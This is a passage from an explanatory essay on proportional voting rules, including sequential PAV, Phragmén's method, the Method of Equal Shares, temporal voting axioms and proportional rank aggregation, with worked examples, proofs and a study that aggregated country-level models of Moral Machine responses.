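| 10 | 10 or 8.75 | 7.5 or 10 | the bloc that lost the tie |

Five seats split four to one, which matches the Droop entitlements. Ten seats split seven to three, exactly in proportion. For separate blocs like these, sequential PAV gives the same result as PAV.

When ballots overlap, an early choice can turn out to be a mistake that the procedure never corrects. Janson repeats an example by Tenow with 50 voters and three seats. A party of 13 votes for K, L and M. The other 37 voters support A, B and C. If they all approve all three, their party wins two seats and the smaller party one. Suppose they split their votes instead:

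| Voters | Approve |
|---|---|
| 1 | A |
| 9 | A, B |
| 9 | A, C |
| 9 | B |
| 9 | C |
| 13 | K, L, M |

A has 19 votes, B and C have 18 each, and K, L and M have 13 each, so A wins the first seat. B and C then have nine full votes and nine half votes each, for a total of 13.5. Both beat K, L and M, so the larger party takes all three seats. The 13 voters who approve K, L and M exceed the Droop threshold of 12.5 but win no seats, so sequential PAV fails Droop JR with only three seats.

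Full PAV elects B, C and one of K, L and M, with a score of 49 compared with 46 for A, B and C. Electing A was the mistake, because B and C together cover the same voters better. With one seat, though, PAV would elect A, so a PAV winner can lose their seat when the committee grows. *Proportional Representation in Approval-based Committee Voting and Beyond* (2018) counts this as a drawback of PAV, along with the amount of computation it requires.

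Sequential PAV satisfies the Hare version of JR for slightly more seats, up to five, and fails it for six or more. Aziz and colleagues showed that it satisfies this version for two seats and used an election with 1,199 voters to show that it fails for ten or more. Sánchez-Fernández and colleagues settled the cases from three to nine seats.

They looked for the worst case with linear programming, a method for maximising a quantity under linear constraints. For each committee size, the program finds ballots that keep the last candidate elected as strong as possible. One such election has 5,992 voters and six seats, so the quota is about 998.7. A group of 1,000 voters approves only c₇. The six winners have 2,000, 1,499, 1,220.5, 1,060.3, 1,017.7 and 1,017.2 points when they are elected, so c₇ never leads and wins no seat. The smallest six-seat example without ties has 108 voters, of whom 18,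 exactly one quota, go unrepresented.

Adjusting the weights does not solve the problem. Aziz and colleagues prove that if the second weight is above zero, the sequential procedure fails JR for large enough committees. If every weight after the first is zero, it satisfies JR but fails PJR. For example, suppose four voters approve c₁ and c₂, one approves c₃, and one approves c₄, with three seats to fill. After c₁ or c₂ wins, the four voters no longer count, so c₃ and c₄ take the other seats and the four voters get only one winner, although they make up two quotas.

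### Rules built on payments

Voters can also fill a committee by buying its seats one at a time. The Swedish mathematician Lars Edvard Phragmén devised such a rule, *sequential Phragmén*, more than a century ago. Every voter earns money at the same steady rate, and each seat costs one unit. As soon as a candidate's supporters together hold one unit, they buy that candidate a seat and their balances return to zero.

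The blocs of 70 and 30 voters buy seats in the same order as in the table above, with the same tie for the ninth seat. In Tenow's election, the rules give different results. A's 19 supporters buy the first seat after 1/19 of a time unit, or about 0.053. The smaller party's 13 voters buy the second seat at 1/13, or about 0.077. B's supporters can't afford a seat until about 0.082, because half of them have just spent their money on A.

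Sequential Phragmén satisfies the Droop version of PJR. The following proof is Janson's, in slightly different terms. Suppose that the last seat is filled at time t, and that s voters deserve ℓ winners but approve at most ℓ−1 of the winners between them. They have spent at most ℓ−1 units and have at most one unit left, since otherwise they would already have bought another candidate they all approve. Their total income, s × t, is therefore at most ℓ. The other n−s voters paid for at least k−ℓ+1 winners on their own, so (n−s) × t is at least k−ℓ+1. These inequalities imply that s is at most ℓ × n/(k+1), so the group was too small to deserve ℓ winners under the Droop quota.

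The rule fails EJR. Janson gives an election with 2,409 voters and 12 seats, in which 409 voters all approve A and B. Of these, 200 also approve C₁ and the other 209 also approve C₂. Two Hare quotas are 401.5 voters, so EJR requires at least one of the 409 to approve at least two winners. The rule elects C₁ to C₁₂, so each of them approves only one.

In the *Method of Equal Shares*, each voter gets all their money, k/n units, at the start, and a seat again costs one unit. A candidate's supporters split the cost equally, except that anyone who cannot afford an equal share pays whatever they have left. At each step, the rule elects the candidate with the lowest equal share, and it stops when no candidate's supporters can afford a seat.

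This rule satisfies the Hare version of EJR because it always elects the cheapest candidate first. The members of an ℓ-cohesive group have at least ℓ units between them, so together they could pay for ℓ shared candidates if each member spent 1/ℓ of their budget on each candidate. Suppose that no member has ℓ winners. Then some shared candidate lost, so at least one member could no longer afford a 1/ℓ share. That member has at most ℓ−1 winners, so they must have spent more than 1/ℓ of their budget on one of them. But the first time any member paid that much, everyone in the group could still afford 1/ℓ, so the shared candidate was cheaper and the rule would have elected that candidate instead.

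With standard budgets, the method fails even Droop JR. Suppose the blocs of 70 and 30 fill three seats, and each seat costs one unit. Each voter has 0.03 units, so the blocs hold 2.1 and 0.9 units. The larger bloc buys two seats, but the smaller bloc cannot afford one, although it has more than the 25 voters that Droop requires. The third seat stays empty. Casey and Elkind fix this by multiplying all budgets by (k+1)n/(kn+1), about 1.33 here. The smaller bloc then has about 1.2 units and buys the third seat. The total budget is always just under k+1 units, so the voters can never buy more than k seats. With these larger budgets, the method satisfies Droop EJR+.

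Another way to fill empty seats is to continue with sequential Phragmén, letting voters keep what they have left. The resulting committee is *priceable*, which means that some equal budget for all voters meets these conditions:

- Voters pay only for winners they approve, and nobody spends more than the budget.
- Each winner receives exactly one unit.
- The supporters of each losing candidate have at most one unit left between them.

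The last condition rules out committees that pass over a candidate whose supporters still had plenty of money left. Casey and Elkind prove that every priceable committee with k members satisfies Droop PJR.

PAV committees can fail this test. Baychkov gives an election with 11 voters and three seats. Voters 1 to 9 approve c₁, voters 1 to 7 approve c₂, voters 6 to 9 approve c₃, voters 1 to 5 approve c₄, and voters 10 and 11 approve c₅. PAV elects c₁, c₂ and c₅. Only voters 10 and 11 can pay for c₅, so each voter's budget must be at least half a unit. Voters 1 to 9 therefore have at least 4.5 units together and spend two on c₁ and c₂, which leaves at least 2.5. Each of these nine voters approves c₃ or c₄, so the supporters of at least one of these losing candidates have more than one unit left.

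Baychkov avoids the problem by letting PAV leave seats empty and deducting n/k points, one Hare quota, for every seat it fills. In the same election, a candidate must add at least 3.67 points to win a seat. Once c₁ has a seat, no other candidate adds more than 3.5, so c₁ is the only winner. This version still satisfies EJR+, and voters with budgets of k/n each could always pay for the winners they approve.

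## Can groups take their share over a series of decisions?

The simplest way to give every type its share is to let the types take turns. If 70% of people hold a scoring vector θ and 30% hold its opposite, −θ, the community can use θ for 700 of every 1,000 batches and −θ for the other 300. Each type agrees with how every pair is ranked in its own batches and with none of the rankings in the other type's. If all batches are the same size, the agreement rates are exactly 70% and 30%.

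A type's own turns guarantee that it agrees with at least its population share of pairs. Types that are less opposed get more than their share, because they also agree with some pairs on other types' turns. In the example with three food pantries, the rankings under the weights (−1, 2) and (−2, 1) agree on one pair in three. Suppose 70% of people hold the first weights and 30% the second. Over a series of such batches, the first type agrees with 0.7 + 0.3/3 = 80% of pairs and the second with 0.3 + 0.7/3, or about 53%.

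A fixed rota could still favour one type, for instance if its turns kept falling on days with few donations. Drawing lots for each batch avoids this. If each type's chance of being drawn equals its population share, it gets at least that share of agreement on average. Economists call this method *random dictatorship*. In *Fair mixing*, Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2017) treat lotteries, time shares and divisions of money as versions of one problem. One of their examples is a club that must schedule weekly meetings when no time suits everyone.

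Taking turns has two drawbacks. The first is that it treats like cases differently. Pantry A comes last under one type's weights and first under the other's, so its chance of getting a donation depends on whose turn it is. This may even out over a year of food deliveries, but a patient waiting for a lung may get only one chance. Baharav and colleagues similarly point out that when any method aggregates preferences afresh for each batch, its decisions need not follow from one consistent rule.

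The second drawback of taking turns is that it can miss a compromise. Suppose three equally large types rank recipients A to F. All of them want alphabetical order, except that the first type would swap A and B, the second C and D, and the third E and F. The alphabetical ranking agrees with each type on 14 of the 15 pairs. If they take turns, each type gets 15 pairs in its own turn and 13 in each of the others, an average of about 13.7. All three would do better using the alphabetical ranking every time, even though it is nobody's first choice. This cannot happen with only two types, because turns already give both of them every pair they agree on, and each disputed pair can go to only one of them.

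The loss can be larger when people care about some outcomes more than others. Fain, Goel and Munagala (2016), in *The Core of the Participatory Budgeting Problem*, imagine a town with three projects. Half the residents value the first project at 3/5, the other half value the second at 3/5, and everyone values the third at 2/5. If each resident controls an equal share of the budget, the first two projects get half each, and everyone's benefit is 3/10. Spending the whole budget on the third project would give everyone 2/5.

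### Maximising a sum of logarithms

An objective much like that of proportional approval voting (PAV) finds these compromises and still gives every type its share. Under PAV, a voter who agrees with j decisions adds 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/j to the score. For large j, this sum is close to ln j + 0.577 (both are about 7.485 at j = 1,000).

Suppose there are T decisions and a type agrees with a fraction u of them, so that j = uT. Then ln j = ln u + ln T, and ln T is the same for every type. Over a long series, maximising the PAV score is therefore almost the same as maximising

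α₁ ln u₁ + α₂ ln u₂ + … + α_n ln u_n,

where αᵢ is the population share of type i and uᵢ is its agreement rate. Economists know this as the *Nash product rule*, because maximising the sum of logarithms also maximises the product of the rates, each raised to the power of its share.

The guarantee depends on being able to mix rules over time. If one rule gives the types the agreement rates u and another gives them v, using the second on a fraction t of occasions and the first on the rest gives them (1 − t)u + tv. Every point on the line segment between two available outcomes is therefore available, so the set of available outcomes is *convex*. The proof of the guarantee takes four steps.

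1. Let u* be the agreement rates under the best mixture. All of them are above zero, because taking turns gives every type a positive rate, whereas a single rate of zero would make the sum of logarithms minus infinity.
2. Now replace a small fraction t of the best mixture with any other available mixture, whose rates are u. For small t, the objective changes by about t times the sum of αᵢ(uᵢ − uᵢ*)/uᵢ* over all types. This sum cannot be positive, or u* would not be the best.
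3. The population shares add up to 1, so the sum of αᵢuᵢ/uᵢ* over all types is at most 1.
4. Let the other mixture consist entirely of type i's own rule. Then uᵢ = 1 and no other type's term is negative, so αᵢ/uᵢ* is at most 1. Type i's agreement rate uᵢ* is therefore at least αᵢ.

For the two opposed types, the objective is 0.7 ln u + 0.3 ln(1 − u). This is highest at u = 0.7, so the rule alternates between them. For the three types with six recipients, it uses the alphabetical ranking every time. In the town with three projects, it spends everything on the third.

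Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin use the inequality in step 3 for voters who count equally and either like or dislike each outcome. In *Funding Public Projects* (2020), Brandl, Brandt and colleagues apply the rule to people who pool their donations, weighting each donor's logarithm by the amount given, much as the formula above weights each type by its size.

The same inequality protects groups whose members want different things. Suppose a group with total share s could leave the arrangement, control a fraction s of the occasions, and get nothing from the rest. If some mixture v made every member at least as well off as before and one member better off, s × vᵢ would be at least uᵢ* for every member and greater than uᵢ* for one. The members' terms αᵢvᵢ/uᵢ* would then add up to more than 1, which step 3 rules out. The result is therefore in the core, as Fain and colleagues also prove for budgets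 with linear utilities.

The proof does not work if the community must choose one rule and keep it, because step 2 requires changing the mixture slightly. For example, if the only options are the two opposed types' own rules, one type gets nothing, whichever objective is used. A compromise rule might divide the pairs between the two types, but this proof does not guarantee that. The calculation also requires average agreement rates, so the community must know roughly what items will arrive.

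### Deciding one round at a time

Often nobody knows in advance which batches will arrive. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2024) studies rules for a series of T rounds with the same n voters. In each round, voters approve some of that round's alternatives and the rule chooses one. When a batch has only two items, such as two answers from a language model, a round is a single pair. In larger batches the alternatives could be whole rankings, but approvals would then hide partial agreement. A type that approved only its own ranking would give no support to a ranking that matched it on 14 of 15 pairs.

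A group *agrees* in a round if all its members approve some common alternative. The committee axioms carry over as follows, for a group that agrees in k rounds and has at least ℓ × n/k members:

- *Proportional justified representation* (PJR): in at least ℓ of the T rounds, some member approves the decision.
- *Extended justified representation* (EJR): one and the same member approves at least ℓ decisions.

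The *weak* versions cover only groups that agree in all T rounds. Under the full versions, a group with 30% of the voters can claim 30 of 100 decisions if it always agrees, and 15 if it agrees half the time. Voters of the same type always agree, so weak PJR is enough to guarantee each type its population share of the rounds, rounded down. Bulteau and colleagues introduced both forms of PJR in 2021, and Chandak and colleagues added both forms of EJR. The names changed in a 2025 revision, so older texts call the full versions "strong" and the weak ones PJR and EJR.

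Chandak and colleagues illustrate the axioms with four voters and eight rounds.

| Voter | Approves in rounds 1–6 | Approves in rounds 7–8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b | a, b |
| 2 | a, c | a, c |
| 3 | d | e |
| 4 | d | f |

Voters 1 and 2 are half the electorate and agree in every round, so they can claim four decisions. Voters 3 and 4 agree in six rounds and can claim three. The sequence b, b, c, c, d, d, e, f satisfies PJR, but voters 1 and 2 each approve only two of the eight decisions. The sequence d, d, d, d, a, a, a, a satisfies EJR.

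A group that agrees less often must have a smaller claim, as an election in *Strengthening Proportionality in Temporal Voting* (Phillips, Elkind and colleagues, 2025) shows. In the first of its six rounds, three blocs of four voters approve x, y and z respectively. In each of the other five, all 12 voters want different candidates. Two voters are a sixth of the electorate, so suppose that any two who agree in even one round could claim one of the six decisions. The first round can satisfy only one bloc, which leaves eight voters. The other five rounds satisfy one voter each, so at least three of those eight get nothing. Two of the three must come from the same bloc, so they agreed in the first round but did not get the decision they could claim. In a committee election, the blocs could be given different seats, but here they all need the same round because it is the only one in which their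 members agree.

### What rules can promise without knowing the future

An *online* rule uses only information from past rounds and the current one. A *semi-online* rule also uses the total number of rounds, and an *offline* rule uses everyone's approvals for all rounds, given in advance. Chandak and colleagues adapt one committee rule for each setting.

| Rule | Setting | Weak PJR | PJR | Weak EJR | EJR |
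|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential Phragmén | Online | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Method of Equal Shares | Semi-online | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| PAV | Offline | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

PAV satisfies all four axioms because the exchange proof for committees still works. Changing the decision in one round doesn't affect the other rounds, so the proof can add up the effects of giving the group its common choice in each of the k rounds where it agrees. The sum is the same as for committees, except that k is the number of those rounds instead of the number of seats, so PAV also satisfies the Droop version of the promise. The promise can't be made much stronger. Chandak and colleagues prove that if the group size needed for one decision were any fixed percentage below n/k, then for some series of rounds no set of decisions could satisfy it.

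Sequential Phragmén works online, handling each decision as it arrives and keeping a running total for each voter, called a *load*. Each decision adds one unit of load, divided among voters who approve the chosen alternative. The rule picks the alternative that keeps the highest load among the voters sharing that unit as low as possible. Supporters whose load is already above that level take on none of it.

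The proof that this rule satisfies PJR resembles the one for committees, with loads in place of payments. Suppose a group of s voters deserves ℓ decisions but its members together approve fewer. Their total load is then at most ℓ − 1. In any round where the group agrees, the voters who take on the load of its common choice would each end up with at most ℓ/s, and the rule never picks an option that leads to a higher load. The n − s outsiders can therefore take on at most (n − s) × ℓ/s units in those rounds, which is no more than k − ℓ. But no one in the group approves at least k − ℓ + 1 of the decisions, so the outsiders would have to carry at least k − ℓ + 1 units, which is impossible. Bulteau and colleagues had conjectured that no fast algorithm could find even a weak PJR outcome, but this rule finds one quickly and without information about future rounds.

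However, it fails weak EJR. In a counterexample with ten voters and ten identical rounds, voters 1 to 3 approve a and b, voters 4 to 7 approve a and c, voters 8 and 9 approve b and c, and voter 10 approves b. The rule alternates between a and b. Voters 4 to 9 all approve c in every round, so weak EJR requires at least one of them to approve at least six decisions, but each approves only five.

The Method of Equal Shares fixes this for groups that always agree, but it can fail groups whose agreement ends early. Suppose 100 voters each have one unit of money to spend over ten rounds, and each decision costs ten units. For seven rounds, 70 voters want option a and 30 want option b. Choosing a costs each supporter 1/7, while b would cost each supporter 1/3, so the rule picks a all seven times and the majority runs out of money. In the last three rounds the majority wants c, and each of the other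 30 voters wants a different option, which none of them can afford alone. The usual ways of filling the remaining rounds choose c. The minority gets nothing, although PJR entitles it to two decisions. On the same ballots, sequential Phragmén would give b two of the first seven rounds.

This example helps explain why full EJR is so hard to satisfy without foresight. A group's claim depends on how often its members agree, which nobody knows until the end. If voters approved nothing after round k, every group that had agreed until then would still be entitled to its ℓ decisions. A rule that satisfied EJR would therefore have to meet every group's claim to date after each round, even if T were known in advance. It would also have to concentrate approved decisions on one member of each group, although groups overlap and later rounds can change which of them have large claims. According to Chandak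 and colleagues, Elkind and coauthors have proved that no semi-online rule can always do this. PAV can, because it takes all the rounds into account before fixing the first decision.

When Chandak and colleagues revised their paper in March 2025, it was still an open question whether an online rule can satisfy weak EJR. They show that such a rule would settle the well-known question of whether a committee rule can satisfy EJR and never remove a winner when the committee grows.

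Deciding early can also waste chances to compromise. In another of their examples, two voters both approve a in the first two of seven rounds, but after that one wants c and the other wants d. Five other voters always want b. Sequential Phragmén and Equal Shares choose b five times and c and d once each. Choosing a twice and b five times would give the first two voters two decisions each instead of one, and the other five would still get five. PAV never produces an outcome that could be improved for some voters without making it worse for others.

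Phillips and colleagues prove that it is always possible to satisfy EJR+, a stronger axiom than EJR. EJR+ applies to any group that agrees in even one round. It requires that either the whole group approves the decision in that round, or some member approves enough of the decisions in other rounds. The required number depends on how many members could be satisfied together, and in how many rounds. A computer can quickly check whether a series of decisions satisfies EJR+, but no known method can quickly check EJR in every case.

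They also find that taking turns, with each voter deciding equally often, satisfies a strong collective guarantee if the number of rounds, T, is a multiple of the number of voters, n, and everyone always approves something. This works because a group of s voters decides s × T/n of the rounds, and at least one member approves each of those decisions. But voters in a group may pick personal favourites even when there is an alternative they all approve, so no single member is sure to approve more than T/n of the decisions.

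Any proportional arrangement may lower the total number of approvals. With opposed groups of 70 and 30 voters, always following the majority pleases 70 voters per round. Dividing the rounds in proportion pleases an average of 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30 = 58, however long the series is. Justified representation (JR), the weakest axiom, requires only one decision for the minority, so the average loss per round shrinks as the series gets longer. Teh (2026) proves in *The Price of Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting* that this contrast is general. The worst-case loss under JR vanishes when rounds greatly outnumber voters. Under PJR, EJR and EJR+, the highest possible total can exceed the best proportional total by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of voters, even when the number of rounds grows with the number of voters.

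### How long can a voter wait?

Voters can get their fair share over a thousand rounds and still have a very long losing streak. Lackner drew attention to this in 2020 when he introduced *perpetual voting*, in which a group makes decisions one at a time, without knowing the later ones, and gives more weight to voters who have lost out before. A *dry spell* is a run of rounds in which a voter approves none of the decisions.

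*Perpetual Voting* (Lackner and Maly, 2021) examines simple rules of this kind. One rule, Perpetual PAV, gives a voter who has approved j past decisions a weight of 1/(j+1). If preferences never change and each voter approves exactly one alternative, each alternative wins at least its proportional number of rounds, rounded down. Perpetual PAV is the only rule that guarantees this among those whose weights depend only on a voter's past wins. But when approvals overlap, it can fail even weak PJR, for the same reason sequential PAV fails on a six-seat committee.

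Lackner and Maly also prove that dry spells have no upper limit under any rule whose weights depend only on wins or only on losses. In an invented example of a long dry spell, three voters use Perpetual PAV. For 90 rounds, Ann and Bob want one thing and Carl another, so Ann and Bob win 60 rounds and Carl wins 30. Then Bob starts siding with Carl. Ann's weight stays at 1/61, while Bob and Carl begin with a combined weight of 1/61 + 1/31, so Ann loses the next 78 rounds. She has still approved 60 of the 168 decisions, more than a third.

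Perpetual Reset adds one to a voter's weight after each loss and resets it to one after a win. With n voters, nobody can lose 2n − 2 rounds in a row, but the rule fails even a minimal test of proportionality. A more complicated rule, Perpetual Consensus, passes that test and also limits how many rounds in a row a voter can lose. However, it satisfies none of the group axioms that Chandak and colleagues study, so adopting it is not enough for a community that cares about both waiting times and group shares.

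### Letting models of countries vote

Chandak and colleagues compared these rules in simulations and on American ballots and moral dilemmas. The simulations placed voters in clusters on a plane and let them approve nearby alternatives. Choosing the most approved alternative each time gave the highest average satisfaction, but the least satisfied quarter of voters got almost nothing in two of the four voter arrangements. Taking turns did better for that quarter but gave the lowest average satisfaction of all the rules in every setting. This version of turn-taking was fairly crude because the voter in charge picked the first alternative they approved in a fixed order, whether or not others liked it.

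The ballot data came from elections in California and Colorado, where people vote on many offices and measures at once. Shasta County had 41 sets of ballots, averaging 32 issues and 1,682 voters each. PAV spread satisfaction more equally than the actual majority method, and average satisfaction was almost as high. An offline rule is practical here because all the votes arrive together.

Their third test is the most relevant to shared AI rules. It used the Moral Machine, a website where people judged whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Respondents had given only about 13 answers each, too few for accurate personal models, so Chandak and colleagues trained one model for each of the 197 countries with more than 100 answers. AIhub's summary of the work, *Proportional aggregation of preferences for sequential decision making* (2024), gives an average of about 200 comparisons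 per country. For comparison, the researchers trained a single pooled model on 100 answers from each country.

The main test had 100 rounds with 100 alternatives each. Each country's model approved its top-ranked alternative, and a voting rule chose one from these approvals. The pooled model chose the alternative it scored highest. In 84% of the rounds, it made the same choice as plain approval voting, which follows the largest bloc of countries. Equal amounts of training data therefore did not give the countries proportional influence.

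Sequential Phragmén, Equal Shares, PAV and two rules from perpetual voting agreed with the pooled model less often. All five produced a much lower Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is zero when everyone is equally satisfied. They also raised satisfaction among the countries near the bottom, but lowered average satisfaction somewhat.

Each country had one vote regardless of its population. The test measured satisfaction using the models' predictions, so any errors in the models affect the results. The alternatives were also unusually divisive, because Chandak and colleagues drew them from the 500 that the country models ranked most differently, out of a pool of 240,000. When they drew alternatives at random, the models mostly agreed, so there was much less disagreement for the voting rules to resolve.

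## Can one ranking give each group its share?

Types can take turns over many batches, but each batch gets only one ranking, so sharing within a batch has to happen among its pairs. *Proportional Representation in Rank Aggregation* proves that, whatever rankings people want, some ranking agrees with every type on at least its population share of the pairs, rounded down. A simple procedure finds such a ranking. Groups whose members want different rankings are harder to satisfy, and how much agreement they can be guaranteed depends on how we measure it.

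### Rankings as ballots

The paper treats rankings as approval ballots over ordered pairs, so the final ranking is a committee with one winner for each pair of items. Most such committees are not rankings. With five items, there are 1,024 ways to choose an order for each of the ten pairs, but only 120 avoid cycles such as A above B, B above C and C above A. An ordinary committee rule could elect a cycle, so Lederer had to design new rules. The axioms carry over more easily than the rules.

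- *Unanimous justified representation* (uJR): every type with a population share of at least 1/k agrees with the final ranking on at least one pair.
- *Unanimous proportional justified representation* (uPJR): every type with a share α agrees with the final ranking on at least αk pairs, rounded down.
- *Strong proportional justified representation* (sPJR): for every group with a share α, at least αk of the final ranking's pairs, rounded down, appear in the ranking of at least one member.

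The number in uPJR is the type's Hare entitlement. In an example from the paper, 50% of people want the ranking A, B, C, D, E; 40% want D, E, A, B, C; and 10% want E, D, C, B, A. Their entitlements are five, four and one of the ten pairs, respectively.

| Final ranking | Pairs for the 50% | Pairs for the 40% | Pairs for the 10% | Strongest axiom it satisfies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | 10 | 4 | 0 | None |
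| A, B, C, E, D | 9 | 3 | 1 | uJR |
| A, C, E, D, B | 6 | 4 | 4 | uPJR |
| A, D, E, B, C | 6 | 8 | 4 | sPJR |

The ranking A, C, E, D, B fails sPJR because of the two larger types. Together they make up 90% of people, so nine of the ranking's ten pairs should appear in at least one of their rankings. Only eight do, because both types rank B above C and D above E.

uJR is easy to satisfy. With five items there are 120 possible rankings, so at least one of them has the support of no more than 1/120 of the population. If the community adopts the exact reverse of that ranking, everyone else agrees with at least one pair. This meets uJR, but it could leave a type of 40% with a single pair.

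### Why the usual rules follow the majority

The best-known method for combining rankings, the *Kemeny rule*, picks the ranking with the smallest total disagreement. It counts the pairs that each type orders differently from a ranking, weights each count by the type's population share, and adds them up. If one type makes up more than half the population, the rule always picks that type's ranking. Any other ranking differs from it on some number of pairs, d. Switching to that ranking would add d disagreements for the majority and remove at most d for each of the other types. Total disagreement would rise because the majority has more weight than the other types combined.

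The Borda rule, which the food study used to combine its participants' models, can be just as one-sided. It gives an item one point for every item below it on a person's list. Suppose 51% of people rank A to E alphabetically and 49% want the reverse. A then averages 0.51 × 4 = 2.04 points, and B to E average 2.02, 2.00, 1.98 and 1.96. The result is the majority's ranking, which puts every pair of items in the opposite order to the one the other 49% want.

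The Kemeny rule can also closely follow a single ranking that has less than half the weight. *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings* (Lederer, Peters and Wąs, 2024) combines three rankings of 25 cities, weighting GDP per person at 40%, clean air at 30% and sunshine at 30%. The top 12 cities in the Kemeny ranking are the 12 richest, in the same order except that Tokyo moves up two places.

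The Kemeny rule is well justified when all the rankings are noisy guesses at one true order, because under a standard model of such errors, the Kemeny ranking is the one most likely to be true. But people who disagree about need and distance aren't making errors about a shared fact, so this argument does not justify letting a majority decide every pair.

### Squaring the disagreements

Kemeny proposed another rule in 1959, which later researchers almost entirely ignored. It squares each type's number of disagreements before adding them up, so one type with ten disagreements counts as much as four equally large types with five each. This rule, which Lederer and colleagues call the *Squared Kemeny rule*, works like a mean, while the ordinary Kemeny rule works like a median.

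With two types, the rule divides the disputed pairs in proportion. Suppose the types disagree on d pairs, and the final ranking goes against the first type on x of them and against the second on the other d − x. If the first type has a share α, the total cost is

αx² + (1 − α)(d − x)².

This is lowest at x = (1 − α)d, so the first type wins a fraction α of the disputed pairs, up to rounding. A ranking with this split always exists, because we can turn one type's ranking into the other's by swapping neighbouring items, one disputed pair at a time. For six hotels in New Haven, the rankings by price and by user score disagreed on ten pairs. With a weight of 70% on price, the Squared Kemeny ranking followed price on seven pairs and user score on three. Lederer and colleagues prove that, among rules that minimise a weighted total of costs, only Squared Kemeny always divides the disputed pairs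 between two types in this way.

The rule also moves the cities as one would hope. Dubai, the sunniest, rises from 11th in the Kemeny ranking to fifth, and Dublin, the least sunny, falls from fourth to 11th.

With more types, however, Squared Kemeny can leave one of them with nothing. Lederer gives this example:

| Share | Ranking | Disagreements with E, D, C, B, A | Cost (share × square) |
|---|---|---|---|
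| 10% | A, B, C, D, E | 10 | 10.0 |
| 30% | A, E, D, C, B | 4 | 4.8 |
| 30% | B, E, D, C, A | 3 | 2.7 |
| 30% | C, D, E, B, A | 3 | 2.7 |

The rule picks E, D, C, B, A, with a total cost of 20.2. This is the exact reverse of what the 10% want, although they are entitled to one pair. Moving A up one place would give them that pair, lowering their cost by 1.9 and the cost for the type that wants A, E, D, C, B by 2.1. But the other two types would lose a pair each, adding 2.1 per type, so the total would rise to 20.4.

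The same construction works for any number of items from five up. With 50 items, a type with 0.8% of the population can be entitled to ten pairs and get none. Lederer and colleagues computed the worst cases for six items and found that the rule can reverse the ranking of even a type with about 17% of the population, which is entitled to two of the 15 pairs. Larger types got roughly their share in the worst case. Lederer and colleagues also proved that for long rankings, the rule never reverses the ranking of a type with more than a quarter of the population.

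Finding the Squared Kemeny ranking is NP-complete even for four equally large types. In practice, Lederer and colleagues could solve it reasonably quickly for up to 80 items.

### Buying places in the ranking

The *Proportional Sequential Borda rule* guarantees every type its entitlement. It fills the ranking from the top, and the types pay for each place out of budgets that reflect their shares. A type's starting budget is its population share times the number of pairs, so the budgets add up to one unit per pair. The rule then repeats these steps:

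1. Each type gives every remaining item a score equal to its current budget times the number of remaining items it ranks lower.
2. The item with the highest total score takes the next place.
3. The price of that place is the number of items still left, because the winner now stands above all of them.
4. The types split the price in proportion to what they contributed to the winner's score. A type that cannot afford its part pays whatever it has left.

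Suppose 60% of people rank five items A, B, C, D, E and 40% rank them D, E, A, C, B. There are ten pairs of items, so the groups' budgets are 6 and 4. For first place, A scores 6 × 4 = 24 from the larger group, which ranks it above four items, and 4 × 2 = 8 from the smaller group, which ranks it above two. Its total of 32 is the highest, so A goes first. This uses four units of budget, split in the ratio 24 to 8, so three come from the larger group and one from the smaller.

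| Place | Budgets (60% type, 40% type) | Scores | Winner | Price | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6, 4 | A 32, D 22, B 18, C 16, E 12 | A | 4 | 3, 1 |
| 2 | 3, 3 | D 12, B 9, C 9, E 6 | D | 3 | 0.75, 2.25 |
| 3 | 2.25, 0.75 | B 4.5, C 3, E 1.5 | B | 2 | 2, 0 |
| 4 | 0.25, 0.75 | E 0.75, C 0.25 | E | 1 | 0, 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.25, 0 | C 0 | C | 0 | 0, 0 |

After the first place is filled, the two types have equal budgets, and the smaller type's favourite, D, takes second place. B takes third, and the larger type pays the whole price because the smaller type ranks B last. The smaller type then has more money left, so E takes fourth place ahead of C, although the smaller type cannot pay the full price.

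The final ranking is A, D, B, E, C. It agrees with the larger type on seven pairs and with the smaller type on six, while they were entitled to six and four. The counts add up to more than ten because both types want A above B, A above C and D above E. Of the other seven pairs, four go to the larger type and three to the smaller.

Lederer also compares the rules on an example with seven items, where a type with 10% of the population is entitled to two of the 21 pairs. It gets none under the Kemeny rule, one under Squared Kemeny and four under Sequential Borda. Sequential Borda is also much easier to compute, since filling each place in the ranking takes only a few sums.

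### Why every type gets its entitlement

The proof is similar to the one for priceable committees. A ranking is *rank-priceable* if the types could have paid for it under these conditions:

- For each item, a type pays at most one unit for every item that it wants lower and that the final ranking puts lower.
- No type spends more than its budget.
- The payments for an item add up to no more than its price.
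- Less than one unit is left over in total.

Every rank-priceable ranking satisfies uPJR. Suppose a type is entitled to ℓ pairs but agrees with the final ranking on at most ℓ − 1. Its budget is at least ℓ units, but by the first condition it can spend at most one unit on each pair where it agrees, so it spends at most ℓ − 1. It therefore has at least one unit left, which the last condition rules out.

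Sequential Borda meets the conditions. The second and third follow directly from how the rule splits the price. For the first, suppose r other items are left when an item wins, and a type with budget b ranks u of them below the winner. If the winning score is S, the type pays at most r × b × u/S. The type's favourite remaining item scores at least r × b from this type alone. The winner scores at least as much, so S is at least r × b, and the type pays at most u.

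The last condition depends on the types being able to pay. The total budget starts equal to the number of pairs of items. As long as the types pay every price in full, it stays equal to the number of pairs among the r+1 remaining items, which is r(r+1)/2. The average score is then r²(r+1)/4, and the winner scores at least that. So no type owes more than 4/(r+1) of its budget, and every type can pay in full when r is at least three. When three items are left, the types have three units between them. Some may run short, but Lederer shows that at most 1.5 units remain after the next place is filled and at most 0.75 after the one following.

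The payment conditions also exclude some absurd rankings that uPJR allows. Suppose six equally large types all put D fourth and E last, but each orders A, B and C differently. Each type is entitled to one of the ten pairs. The ranking D, E, A, B, C puts everyone's two least favourite items at the top, but it satisfies uPJR because all six types want D above E, which gives each at least one pair. This ranking is not rank-priceable, because nobody would pay for E in second place. The types could spend at most four units on D, two on A and one on B, leaving three of their ten units unspent.

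This example shows that uPJR guarantees little to a diverse population. If everyone's ranking is slightly different, each type is tiny and is entitled to almost nothing, no matter how much people agree.

### When a group pays too much

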